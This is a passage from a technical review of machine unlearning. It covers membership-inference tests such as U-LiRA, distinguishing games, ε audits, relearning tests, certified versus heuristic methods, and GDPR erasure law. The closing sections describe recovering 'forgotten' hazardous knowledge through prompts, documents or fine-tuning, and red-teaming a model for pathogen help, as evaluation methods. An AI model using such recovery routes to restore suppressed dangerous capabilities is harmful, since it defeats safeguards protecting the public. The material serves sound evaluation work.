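The multiple a still has to be tuned. In the one-number example, if the model trained on the record 4 first, the forget vector is 2 and the final model is at 5.5. Subtracting the whole vector gives 3.5, while subtracting a quarter of it gives the correct 5. If the model trained on 4 last, the vector is −0.5 and subtracting all of it gives 5. The right multiple depends on how much training came afterwards, and MSA comes with no proof that the chosen value is close enough.

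The lower bound of Radić and colleagues also concerns the worst case. It means that no forget-only method can be guaranteed to work for every dataset and request, but one may still work well on many of them. The bound does not apply when a developer only wants to suppress a model's hazardous answers, because that does not require matching a retrained model.

Radić and colleagues have not calculated their bounds for modern neural networks. Large models memorise a good deal of their training data, so some may already contain the information needed for deletion. It is an open question whether an unlearning procedure could find that information and use it to obtain a certificate.

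## What tests of heuristic unlearning find

No theorem guarantees that a heuristic method will come close to retraining, but it may still do so on the models and requests that developers have in practice. Only experiments can show whether it does, and their results depend heavily on how strong the test is.

### How a weak test can pass a leaking model

The simplest test measures accuracy on the forget set. As explained earlier, low accuracy is the wrong goal for a random forget set. Even a model that matches the retrained model's accuracy can reveal which examples it was trained on, because accuracy doesn't measure confidence. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on a picture from the forget set, while models that never trained on the picture give it about 0.55. All of them get the label right, but the classifier's extra confidence reveals that it was trained on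 the picture.

Membership inference uses a model's confidence or loss on an example to infer whether the model was trained on it. Many unlearning papers use a low-compute version that applies one rule to every example, such as a single loss threshold. If the rule separates forgotten examples from test examples no better than guessing, the unlearning method passes.

But applying one rule to every example can miss leaks that go in opposite directions. Suppose models that never trained on two pictures have a loss of 1 on the easy picture and 2 on the hard one. Unlearning raises the loss on the easy picture too far, to 2, but raises the loss on the hard one, which the original model had memorised, only to 1. The two losses are 1 and 2 whether the pictures were forgotten or never seen, so no single threshold can separate forgotten pictures from unseen ones. Someone who knows the usual loss for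 each picture can identify both as forgotten, because 2 is too high for the easy picture and 1 is too low for the hard one.

### U-LiRA: a separate rule for each example

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) use this knowledge in a test called U-LiRA, named after the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a strong form of membership inference. To test one example, they train many models on data that includes it and run the unlearning method on each, then train many others without it. For every model, they record the probability p that it gives the example's correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). They fit one bell curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models that never saw the example.

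They then check which curve is higher at the value from the model under test. Suppose the unlearned models average 3 and the others average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92. The first curve is 2.7 times as high as the second at 2.5, so if the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the example was in the training data is 73 per cent.

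In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, with 200 images of one class in each set. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half for fitting the curves and half for testing.

Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule test both had an accuracy of just over 78 per cent. After SCRUB, or after a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing parameters towards zero, the single-rule test fell below 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much, so if the single-rule test scored 54 per cent, U-LiRA would score between 58 and 62. The two tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the single-rule test, which takes less compute, may be good enough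 for choosing between methods even though it understates how much each one leaks.

Unlearning also made some people's data easier to identify. Every method left U-LiRA more confident about some of the forget images than before unlearning. Gradient difference made nearly 70 per cent of the retained images easier to identify, and SCRUB more than half, probably because these methods train further on the retain set and fit it more closely.

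A developer who tests only one unlearned model may also get a good result by chance. Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models for each image, varying only the order of the training batches. For one image, U-LiRA's average probability that it had been in the training data was more than 90 per cent, yet U-LiRA misjudged the image in ten of the 100 models.

### The same test on a language model

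Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, an older Google language model, on 1,000 general examples and 300 that they wrote themselves: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false answers. They then tried to remove one group of 100 at a time, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the retain set. For the private facts and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80 per cent. With fine-tuning, the random strings were hardest to identify after two passes over the data, but by the tenth pass they were as easy to identify as before unlearning, because their losses had become conspicuously high.

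This experiment probably overstates the leak somewhat. The comparison models were trained on none of the 300 added examples, whereas the unlearned models were trained on all of them and were supposed to forget only 100. Some of U-LiRA's success may come from the other 200. The test also fitted its curves using only ten models of each kind.

Hayes and colleagues then tried to design a method that would beat U-LiRA. They stopped applying forgetting steps to a string once its probability had fallen to the average among models that had never seen it. The probability of many strings kept falling anyway, because steps aimed at the remaining strings also affected the strings they had stopped on. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75 per cent when the run ended. A developer would therefore need to know when to stop forgetting each example and also control how examples affect one another.

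U-LiRA is not the strongest possible test. If unlearning gives an example a very low loss in some runs and a very high one in others, a single bell curve fits the losses badly, and U-LiRA may miss an obvious difference. A method that fails U-LiRA in one setting can also do better in another. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on half the usual data and without the standard random changes to images, so they probably memorised more than a well-trained classifier would.

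### A game against the retrained model

No fixed value of a raw membership score corresponds to perfect deletion. Retraining deletes data perfectly, but a retrained model doesn't always get the lowest score, because the attack's mistakes depend on which examples are in each set. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) address this problem by adapting an approach from cryptography, where researchers judge a scheme by how often an adversary can tell two cases apart.

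In their game, the adversary receives an unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or a test set of the same size, and guesses which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" in the two cases, averaged over every way of dividing the data. Suppose an adversary gives that answer only for blurry photographs, which make up 60 per cent of the forget set and 40 per cent of the test set. On this division it seems to find a 20-point leak, even in a retrained model. Swapping the two sets gives a difference of −20 points, so the average is zero.

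Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has zero advantage against retraining, and that a deletion certificate caps the advantage. Averaging over every division of the data would take far too long, so they also propose a faster approximation, the SWAP test.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the adversary judges whole models instead of examples. The adversary chooses the training data, sees the original model and then chooses the forget set. It receives two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and must identify which is which. A method passes only if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than random guessing.

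They played this game with CIFAR-10 classifiers and three heuristic methods. One trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, another reverses the recorded updates from batches that contained forget examples, and the third shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. The adversary used either a standard membership score or the KL divergence between a model's outputs and the original model's outputs on slightly altered forget images. It won more than 60 per cent of the games for every forget-set size, and every game when the forget set was a whole class.

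The adversary could use the membership score to identify unlearned models because the heuristic methods usually pushed it below the retrained model's. A developer aiming for the lowest possible score would have reported the same result as a success. The adversary could also use the KL score because the unlearned models stayed closer to the original than the retrained models did.

A deterministic method cannot pass the test unless it reproduces retraining exactly, because an adversary who has the original model can run the method and recognise the result. The same is true of earning a deletion certificate.

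The game is stricter than data deletion requires. An unlearned model descends from the original, while the retrained model starts from new random parameters, so an adversary who holds the original can look for similarities that have nothing to do with the forget set. Even SISA, the exact method based on shards, would lose, because one deletion leaves all but one of its constituent models unchanged, whereas a fresh training run would change them all. A method that loses the game therefore differs from retraining from scratch, but the forgotten records may not be the cause. Brimhall and colleagues also show that differential privacy can meet their black-box definition only with enough noise to make the model useless.

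### An audit that puts a number on the leak

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents an audit that converts the accuracy of guesses in a membership test into a lower bound on ε, the value given in a certificate. The audit was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

1. The auditor sets aside a pool of 4,500 training images and divides it into batches. For heuristic methods, each batch is a single image.
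2. In each run, the auditor picks a random half of the batches, trains a model on that half together with the retain set, and uses the unlearning method to remove the half again.
3. Looking only at the unlearned model's outputs, the auditor guesses which batches were in the chosen half. The guesses must include equal numbers of "in" and "out", and the auditor can skip doubtful batches. As in U-LiRA, the guesses rely on bell curves for each image, here fitted to 50 earlier runs.
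4. The auditor repeats this ten times, with 3,000 guesses per run, and calculates the smallest ε that could plausibly allow so many correct guesses.

The retain set is the same in every run, so perfect deletion would produce the same distribution of models whichever half the auditor picked. Under a certificate with δ = 0, the probability of any result is within a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> of its probability under a common reference procedure. The probabilities for two different halves can therefore differ by at most a factor of e<sup>2ε</sup>.

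With only two batches, there are two possible choices, and the auditor can be right with a probability of at most e<sup>2ε</sup>/(e<sup>2ε</sup> + 1). If the auditor is right 95 per cent of the time, e<sup>2ε</sup> must be at least 19, so ε is at least 1.47. With M possible choices, the chance of identifying the right one is at most

e<sup>2ε</sup> / (e<sup>2ε</sup> + M − 1)

Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend this limit to partly correct guesses and allow for luck, so the final bound holds with 95 per cent confidence. The audit is practical because each run includes thousands of guesses. An older kind of audit, which only distinguishes between two forget sets, gave a bound of zero after ten runs even when every guess was right.

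The audit used CIFAR-100 with a small image network, and Shakespeare's plays with a network of about 825,000 parameters that predicts the next character. The forget pool for the images was chosen either at random or from classes that hardly appear in the retain set. For the plays, the removed text came from 33 of 300 speaking roles.

| Method | Images, random pool | Images, separate classes | Shakespeare |
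|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set alone | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

These results were hard to predict from ordinary accuracy. After ascent on the random pool, the image network labelled 59 per cent of forget images and 54 per cent of test images correctly, which is close to what retraining should produce. In the Shakespeare tests, accuracy was almost the same in nearly every setting, while the bounds ranged from 0.17 to 16.06.

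### Reading the high bounds

By Sarmasarkar and colleagues' formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to the auditor getting about two thirds of the 3,000 guesses right. Each image leaks only a little, but the evidence adds up because ε covers the deletion of about 2,250 images at once. The risk to one person among the 2,250 is therefore much smaller than a bound of 80 might seem to imply. Still, a useful certificate for that deletion would need an ε far below 80.

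The Newton-style method, a variant of the Newton step described earlier, had the highest bound even though it came with a certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say its proof requires a convex loss, which the image network did not have. Brimhall and colleagues, who tested the same method, describe it as designed for non-convex models, so the two papers disagree about what the proof covers. Both found it failed in practice. In the distinguishing game, the adversary identified the unlearned model every time at every noise level tested, from 0.00001 to 0.1.

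The audit sets δ to zero, so a high bound does not strictly refute a certificate that allows a small positive δ. For the methods without a certificate, the bound only measures the leak.

### Reading the low bounds

The audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so the 0.17 for ascent on Shakespeare does not prove deletion. A better auditor might find a leak that these guesses missed. The bound also depended on the settings. For a method that mixed forgetting steps into fine-tuning, it was 13.15 on Shakespeare with a low forget weight and a short forgetting phase, but fell to 0.17 with three times the weight and a longer phase.

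A method can also get a low bound by damaging the network. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues added ten times as much noise to the Newton-style method, its bound on CIFAR-100 fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but the network's test accuracy fell from 51 to 19 per cent. An unlearning procedure that always returned an untrained network would have a bound of zero. The audit compares unlearned models with one another and includes no retrained model, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

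This may matter for one of the best heuristic results. When the forget images came from separate classes, mixing a forgetting step into every second update gave a bound of zero. A forgetting step in every third update gave a bound of 18, and the network labelled about half of the test images correctly but only 2.7 per cent of the forget images. More frequent forgetting steps probably left accuracy on the forget images at least as low, and the auditor would then have had little basis for telling which of them had been in the training data. That may be good unlearning, since a retrained model would have seen hardly any images from those classes. On the random pool, where a retrained model would still recognise many of the forget images, the same method had a bound of about 100.

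The certified methods had bounds near zero, which is consistent with their guarantees. But noisy fine-tuning, which combines clipping with added noise, had a bound of about zero even at a nominal ε of 100,000. A guarantee that weak allows practically any leak, so it cannot explain the result. Either the method deletes far more than its proof guarantees, or the auditor was too weak to detect what remained.

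Some evidence suggests that the auditor was weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the certified methods with only six batches of 750 images. With so few batches, even perfect guesses cannot raise the bound above about 4, far below the 80 found for ascent. When they audited ascent with batches of 500 images, the bound fell to between 0 and 1.29. In a linear regression designed to expose differences, their best bound was about 1.5, compared with a nominal ε of 5.

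The audit used large batches because noise makes single images very hard to identify, so the auditor has to combine evidence from many. One check used a simpler way of guessing on noisy fine-tuning with too little noise for a certificate. Batches of 750 gave a bound of 0.112 and batches of 100 gave 0.007, so smaller batches probably would not have exposed the certified version either.

The result for rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, is weak evidence about useful models. The method's proof requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and the original network trained this way reached an accuracy of only about 4 per cent, so it had learned little that it could leak.

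### Recovery tests

All these tests examine a model as it stands, but forgotten material may also come back after a small change to the parameters. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures this by training the unlearned model on the forget set again and adding up its excess error, the amount by which its error is above the final level, at each training step. A model whose excess error is 0.9, then 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has a delay of 1.4, while one whose excess error is 0.9, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has a delay of 2.6. Both models start with the same error, so an accuracy test would show no difference, but the first relearns faster and probably kept more of the forgotten material.

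A recovery test needs a retrained model as its control. Any capable network can learn a class of pictures it was not trained on, and it learns faster if it already recognises similar things. Fast recovery is therefore evidence of a remaining trace only if the unlearned model relearns the class faster than the retrained model learns it. Tran and Woo instead design their unlearning method to make relearning as slow as possible. This has the same fault as maximising the forget loss, because a model that relearns unusually slowly also differs from a retrained one.

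Zhang and colleagues included the retrained model. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which four of the ten classes contained "unlearnable" images, which are slightly altered in order to stop models from learning from them. They removed one class at a time with gradient ascent, influence functions or fine-tuning on the retain set, then measured how much accuracy on that class returned when they moved the parameters a limited distance in a direction that favoured recovery.

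After unlearning with gradient ascent or influence functions, accuracy on the class returned almost to its original level. After unlearning with fine-tuning, accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's under the smaller of two changes and below it under the larger one. Results were similar for classes of ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did better because it took more steps on more retained data, while further training can easily reverse a step that only lowers performance.

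Fine-tuning thus did well in this test but badly in the audit. The two results are compatible because a classifier can lose the ability to recognise a whole class while its confidence on individual images still shows which of them it was trained on.

Membership tests in the same experiments support this reading. None of the three methods consistently brought the tests' success down to the retrained model's level, and fine-tuning and influence functions sometimes raised it. These tests used the unaltered originals of the "unlearnable" images, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary training data. Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as successful if accuracy on the forgotten material was no higher than the retrained model's, so a method that forgot too much would still pass.

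### Recovery in a language model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the language model Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on a collection of sentiment and toxicity tasks, again with alterations meant to hinder learning, and tried to remove three tasks with gradient ascent, NPO and fine-tuning. On one task, all three methods raised the model's accuracy, from 76.1 per cent to between 79.6 and 80.7 per cent, while a model retrained without the task had an accuracy of 66.1 per cent.

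On another task, accuracy fell at first, but modest changes to the parameters restored it. The retrained model, which never saw these tasks, still scored between 66 and 88 per cent on them, presumably because the remaining tasks taught similar skills, so a target of zero would be misleading here. The experiment covers one model and three related tasks, and the parameter changes may have contributed to the odd rise in accuracy.

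Lee and colleagues used their test of internal activations, described earlier, and likewise found that a model trained to say "I don't know" still held most of the names and titles it was meant to forget. This result and those for Mistral suggest that unlearning in language models often changes how a model uses its knowledge to answer, while leaving much of that knowledge in place. Nobody knows how often this happens in the largest current models, because retraining them as controls is too expensive.

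### A proven limit on recovery

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance can return, but to apply it to unlearned models they need a certificate. They start from one retrained model, add random noise of standard deviation σ to its parameters many times, and measure each noisy copy's accuracy on the forgotten data. Suppose a developer wants a limit that holds for 90 per cent of the noisy copies of any model within a distance η of the retrained one. The theorem says to take this percentile of the measured accuracies:

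Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) + η/σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. If η equals σ, this is about the 98.9th percentile. The limit is useful only if accuracy at that percentile is still low.

A certificate extends the limit to unlearned models. If another training run on the retain set would end within η of the chosen retrained model with probability P, a certified unlearned model will also be within η of it with probability at least e<sup>−ε</sup>(P − δ). This lower bound is about 55 per cent when ε = 0.5, P = 0.9 and δ is negligible.

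Separate training runs of deep networks usually end far apart, so P may be close to zero, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only copies with random noise, but someone trying to recover the data could choose the parameters deliberately. Heuristic methods have no proven ε to put into the formula. A developer could still apply the first part of the calculation to one finished model, but would have to repeat it for every new model and deletion request.

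## What is gained by giving up the guarantee, and when that is acceptable

For a small network, a developer may gain almost nothing by giving up the deletion guarantee. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) applied Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning to a heart-disease classifier trained on 55,869 patient records, deleting 5 per cent of them with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The resulting classifier and a retrained one were both right 73.3 per cent of the time, and unlearning took 1.8 seconds, compared with 31.8 for retraining.

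The same method did badly on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. After the noisy steps and five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the network labelled 45.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.3 per cent for the retrained network. With 50 epochs, half as many as retraining used, accuracy reached only 70.9 per cent. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues were promoting a rival method and kept the original paper's settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the theory predicts a large loss of accuracy, because the total noise grows with the number of parameters.

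### Computation and accuracy

The table lists these results alongside those that Koloskova et al. and Mu and Klabjan report for their own methods. For the hospital-stay and face classifiers, the score is AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Certified method | Network and task | Computation, as a share of retraining | Result, with retraining in brackets |
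|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | Small network, heart disease | 6% | 73.3% (73.3%) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 20,000 parameters, CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% (40%) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 20,000 parameters, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 50% (50%) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | New section on a fixed ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 94% | 60% (60%) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Whole ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 45.9% (94.3%) |
| Rewind-to-delete | Small network, length of hospital stays | 7–74% | 0.733 (0.732) |
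| Rewind-to-delete | Whole ResNet-18, faces | 7–74% | 0.948–0.953 (0.984) |

For the equal-accuracy rows on CIFAR images, Koloskova and colleagues set a target accuracy and counted the epochs needed to reach it. The saving in epochs shrank as the target rose, and they accept that retraining may be better for a developer with enough computing power.

The rewind-to-delete rows show that the same amount of noise can be harmless in one network and harmful in another. Mu and Klabjan used σ = 0.01 in all these runs instead of calculating the noise from a chosen ε, so the rows don't measure how much performance is lost to obtain a particular certificate.

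### What a certified model can keep

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) identifies a more fundamental limit on the savings. The proof for noisy fine-tuning covers any starting model, including an untrained one with random parameters, so the results from trained and untrained starts must be hard to tell apart. For example, if the procedure misses an accuracy target in 1 per cent of runs from the trained model, then at ε = 1 it can miss that target in at most about 2.7 per cent of runs from an untrained one.

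Ordinary fine-tuning after the noisy steps preserves the certificate, so the limit applies to the finished model too. Koloskova and colleagues' small network reached 40 per cent accuracy in 10 epochs, while retraining took 18. If the network reliably gets there in 10, an untrained network that goes through the same noisy steps should also need about 10. Much of the saving may then come from the starting point that the noisy steps create rather than from what the original model had learned.

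Gradient difference, NPO and the other heuristic methods have no such limit, so they can keep nearly everything the original model learned. This is their main practical advantage, although what they keep may include what the model learned from the forget set.

A certificate that covers only models close to the original also avoids the limit, but it needs assumptions about the loss. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove one for linear models such as logistic regression. With the usual penalty on large parameters, they show that

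distance between original and retrained parameters ≤ (share of data deleted / strength of penalty) × error on the deleted data

where the error is the retrained model's, measured by the slope of its loss and penalty. If the retrained model predicts the deleted records well, the original is already close to it. Their method takes repeated Newton-like steps on the retained data, then adds noise in proportion to the distance that remains. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise scale is about 20 times that distance. Each further step can shrink the distance quickly, so the noise can become very small. In effect, the developer retrains from a good starting point and uses noise to hide the last small error.

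No certified method seems to have reached a large language model yet. Bogen and colleagues observe that researchers developed nearly all of them for classifiers and similar models, and that these methods do not transfer directly to generative AI. Liu considers fine-tuning data much more manageable than pretraining data because a developer can fine-tune a large model with differential privacy. That would cover customer records used only in fine-tuning, but not a web page in the pretraining corpus.

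Certified methods also need more than the finished model. Besides the retained data and checkpoints described earlier, some need a lot of storage. According to Mu and Klabjan, the storage for a Newton step grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is a trillion numbers, or about four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Gradient ascent and NPO can run with only the model and the forget set.

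### The case for heuristic methods

Liu defends heuristic methods partly because they are fast and easy to apply, while enforcing differential privacy on a large model reduces accuracy too much and takes too much computation. He also doubts that the formal target, the behaviour of a model retrained without the forgotten data, is always clear. If a language model must forget that Joe Biden is a politician, it is unclear what it should say about him instead. A retrained model might have no answer, guess correctly from other facts or be confidently wrong, and nobody knows which without retraining. Two equally plausible answers could therefore differ greatly in how closely they match the retrained model's answer.

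The forget set can be just as unclear, since a newspaper that wants its articles removed cannot list every quotation from them. A certificate needs an exact list of records, so Liu thinks unlearning of this kind may have to rely on experiments. Even with an exact list, someone has to decide how low ε must be, and the guarantee weakens as requests accumulate. At best, the loss grows with the square root of the number of requests, so it would be ten times as large for 100 requests as for one.

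In a 2023 NeurIPS competition, entrants had to produce 512 unlearned versions of a small face classifier, which the organisers compared with 512 retrained ones. Liu reports that the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry 0.12 and plain gradient ascent 0.06. Many of the best entries added noise, reset some of the weights and fine-tuned on the retain set. This is some evidence that heuristic methods can improve considerably when developers optimise for closeness to retraining. But even the winning entry scored well below the retrained models, and the classifier was far smaller than a language model.

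Liu's more lenient standard for correcting a model's faults follows developers' existing practice of releasing models on evidence that they are safe enough. A test of hazardous knowledge can contribute to that evidence.

### The case against

Bogen and colleagues object to treating suppression as removal. They argue that most unlearning methods for generative AI resemble alignment techniques, because they make unwanted output less likely without removing the influence of any training example. They think such methods would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required removing training data.

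Suppression can require the operator to keep the information, because a filter that stops a chatbot from revealing someone's telephone number has to recognise the number. A user can also put unlearned material back into the prompt, and the model may then behave as if it had never unlearned it, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning".

Bogen and colleagues' criticism extends to retraining. Suppose a company deletes one person's health record and retrains its model. A user who supplies the person's age, address and other details may still get a correct guess about the person's illness, because the model learned from similar people. A perfect deletion certificate would not prevent this. Bogen and colleagues accept, though, that suppression may be enough for some legal purposes.

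They and Liu mostly agree on this point. Liu defends heuristics mainly for aims that concern behaviour, which a developer can test. Using the same test to answer a person who wants their data removed is a problem, because a forgetting score of 0.98 looks much more like proof of removal than it is.

### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as withdrawal of consent. The exceptions include legal duties to keep the data and some kinds of research. The article does not mention trained models and sets no technical standard of proof.

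The most relevant official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for ensuring that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently. The Irish authority requested the opinion to find out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

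The EDPB says authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain such data through queries, must be "insignificant", considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stricter testing than one that only employees can access.

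The opinion lists evidence that a company might offer, including careful selection of training data, differential privacy, code reviews, theoretical analysis and tests against attacks such as membership inference. None of these is compulsory or decisive. The EDPB warns that success in attack tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". If an authority cannot confirm that the company's measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

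Neither Article 17 nor the opinion requires a mathematical certificate. A certificate would be useful evidence, but it covers only the deleted records. A perfectly retrained model could still fail the anonymity test because of the records that remain.

*EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that if a company broke the law while developing a model, authorities might fine it, order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or order it to retrain the model. The EDPB also planned further guidelines on anonymisation and on data scraping for generative AI.

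Researchers often go further than these texts. Many read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored records, a reading Bogen and colleagues describe as very much open to debate. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that making the forgotten records anonymous satisfies the right to erasure, and that heuristic methods do not satisfy it because they offer no formal guarantee. The first claim follows from the GDPR's exclusion of anonymous data, provided an authority agrees that the data is anonymous. The second is stricter than the EDPB's opinion, under which experimental evidence can count.

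Suppression can sometimes be enough. Bogen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the European Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. It is uncertain how far the court's reasoning extends from search engines to a model's parameters.

### Protecting the data before training

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose a compromise called EUPG (efficient unlearning with privacy guarantees). The developer makes a protected copy of the dataset, trains a base model on the copy, and fine-tunes that model on the original data before releasing it. When somebody requests deletion, the developer discards the released model and fine-tunes the base model on the retained data alone. The deleted record can then affect the new model only through its protected copy.

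One version uses a form of k-anonymity. The program sorts the records into groups of at least k similar ones and shuffles the values within each group, so the probability of matching a person to their record is at most 1/k. At k = 30, this is 3.3 per cent, below the 9 per cent maximum that the European Medicines Agency recommends for clinical data. The other version adds noise to the values to achieve differential privacy.

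On CIFAR-10 with the full ResNet-18 and k = 30, five epochs of fine-tuning after a deletion reached 85.4 per cent accuracy in 24 seconds, compared with 417 seconds for retraining. With differential privacy, 50 epochs, half as many as retraining, reached 92.6 per cent, within two points of retraining. The preparation takes about as long as one retraining, so the five-epoch version begins to save time with the second request.

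EUPG limits what someone can learn about a deleted record, but it doesn't prove that the model is close to a retrained one. It assumes that an attacker knows of no connection between the deleted and retained records, such as a family relationship that would let one person's retained record reveal a relative's inherited condition.

The experiments protected less than the headline figures suggest. In the patient data, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues protected every attribute except the one the model predicted, whether the patient had heart disease. For images, the version with ε = 1 hides a change of up to 16 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so by the standard rule for combining such changes, the guarantee for a whole image is only ε = 64.

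### Other intermediate options

Partial retraining, as in SISA, guarantees exact deletion, but large requests can remove its advantage over full retraining. When Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues deleted a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, the request affected all five shards, and SISA took 530 seconds, longer than full retraining. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 69.2 per cent. They attribute the drop to the small amount of data in each shard, but the shards were almost as large after the deletion as before, so this does not explain it.

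The developer of an image generator may want to limit how often a forbidden concept appears. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a statistical bound on this leakage. It uses automatic classifiers to measure failures in the prompt and in the image network, then adds margins for sampling error and for the classifiers' own mistakes. The four sampling margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the earlier bound for random forget sets. Keeping each margin at one percentage point, with 95 per cent overall confidence, requires about 22,000 samples per margin. Even if no leak appears, the bound is then 4 per cent plus the classifiers' measured error rates. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so a user who finds an unusual prompt may produce the forbidden concept far more often.

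| Option | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EUPG | A limit on what the model reveals about a deleted record | Distance from a retrained model |
| Retraining in part | Exact deletion of the listed records | Whether the list is complete |
| Checking the developer's procedure | That the developer ran the stated procedure | Whether that procedure deletes anything |
| Leakage bound for a concept | A maximum failure rate for one kind of prompt | Influence of the training data, and other prompts |

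SAUL's prediction-level certificate belongs with the leakage bound, since it also concerns failures on specified inputs.

### A hospital record under an erasure request

Suppose a hospital has trained a small network to predict long stays, and a former patient asks the hospital to erase their data. The hospital may have a legal duty to keep the clinical file, but the patient can still object to its use in the model. If the hospital agrees or has to comply, it should retrain the network without that patient's data. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues retrained their heart-disease network in about half a minute on a single graphics card, so a heuristic method would save too little time to matter.

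A training run on a dataset without the patient would be sufficient evidence if an independent auditor can repeat it. The auditor also has to check that every relevant row is gone, since one patient can have up to 24 hospital stays in the intensive-care data that Mu and Klabjan used. If retraining the model after each request is too expensive, the hospital could use a certified method with a small ε, provided that the model meets the proof's conditions and the auditor confirms that the hospital followed the procedure. It could also collect requests until the next scheduled retraining, if the legal deadline allows.

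Neither a low score on the patient's record nor a single membership test would be enough. In Mu and Klabjan's hospital experiment, a standard membership test gave AUC values between 0.504 and 0.515 for every unlearning method and for retraining. The test could hardly distinguish deleted patients from patients never used in training in any of the models, so passing it was almost no evidence of deletion. Tests of this kind can still support a different legal argument, that the model is anonymous and the duty to erase doesn't extend to it. The hospital would then need to show that the model resists a wide range of attacks, for all its patients.

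### A hazardous topic in a language model

Suppose a developer wants a language model to stop helping people make a dangerous pathogen. A heuristic method is acceptable if the developer tests for the harm it is supposed to prevent. Nobody has asked for a record to be removed, and a deletion certificate for a few virology papers would not be sufficient, because matching a model retrained without them is the wrong target.

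Multiple-choice accuracy no better than guessing is reasonable initial evidence of forgetting. The developer then needs experts to attempt realistic tasks with the model in many wordings and languages. Some prompts should include relevant documents, since the model might use them to recover what it seems to have forgotten. If people can download the parameters, the tests must include further training on hazardous material. The developer should also measure performance in ordinary biology, because a method that damages it may not be worth using.

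If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no useful help, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that such prompts succeed less than about 0.1 per cent of the time. But attackers do not draw prompts at random, so skilled people should also spend a fixed amount of time trying to break the model, and the developer should report how long they had. Bogen and colleagues add that people can put harmless-looking answers to harmful use, which no test of single answers will detect. Good results would justify releasing the model under the conditions tested, but not telling a virologist that their papers no longer have any influence on the model.
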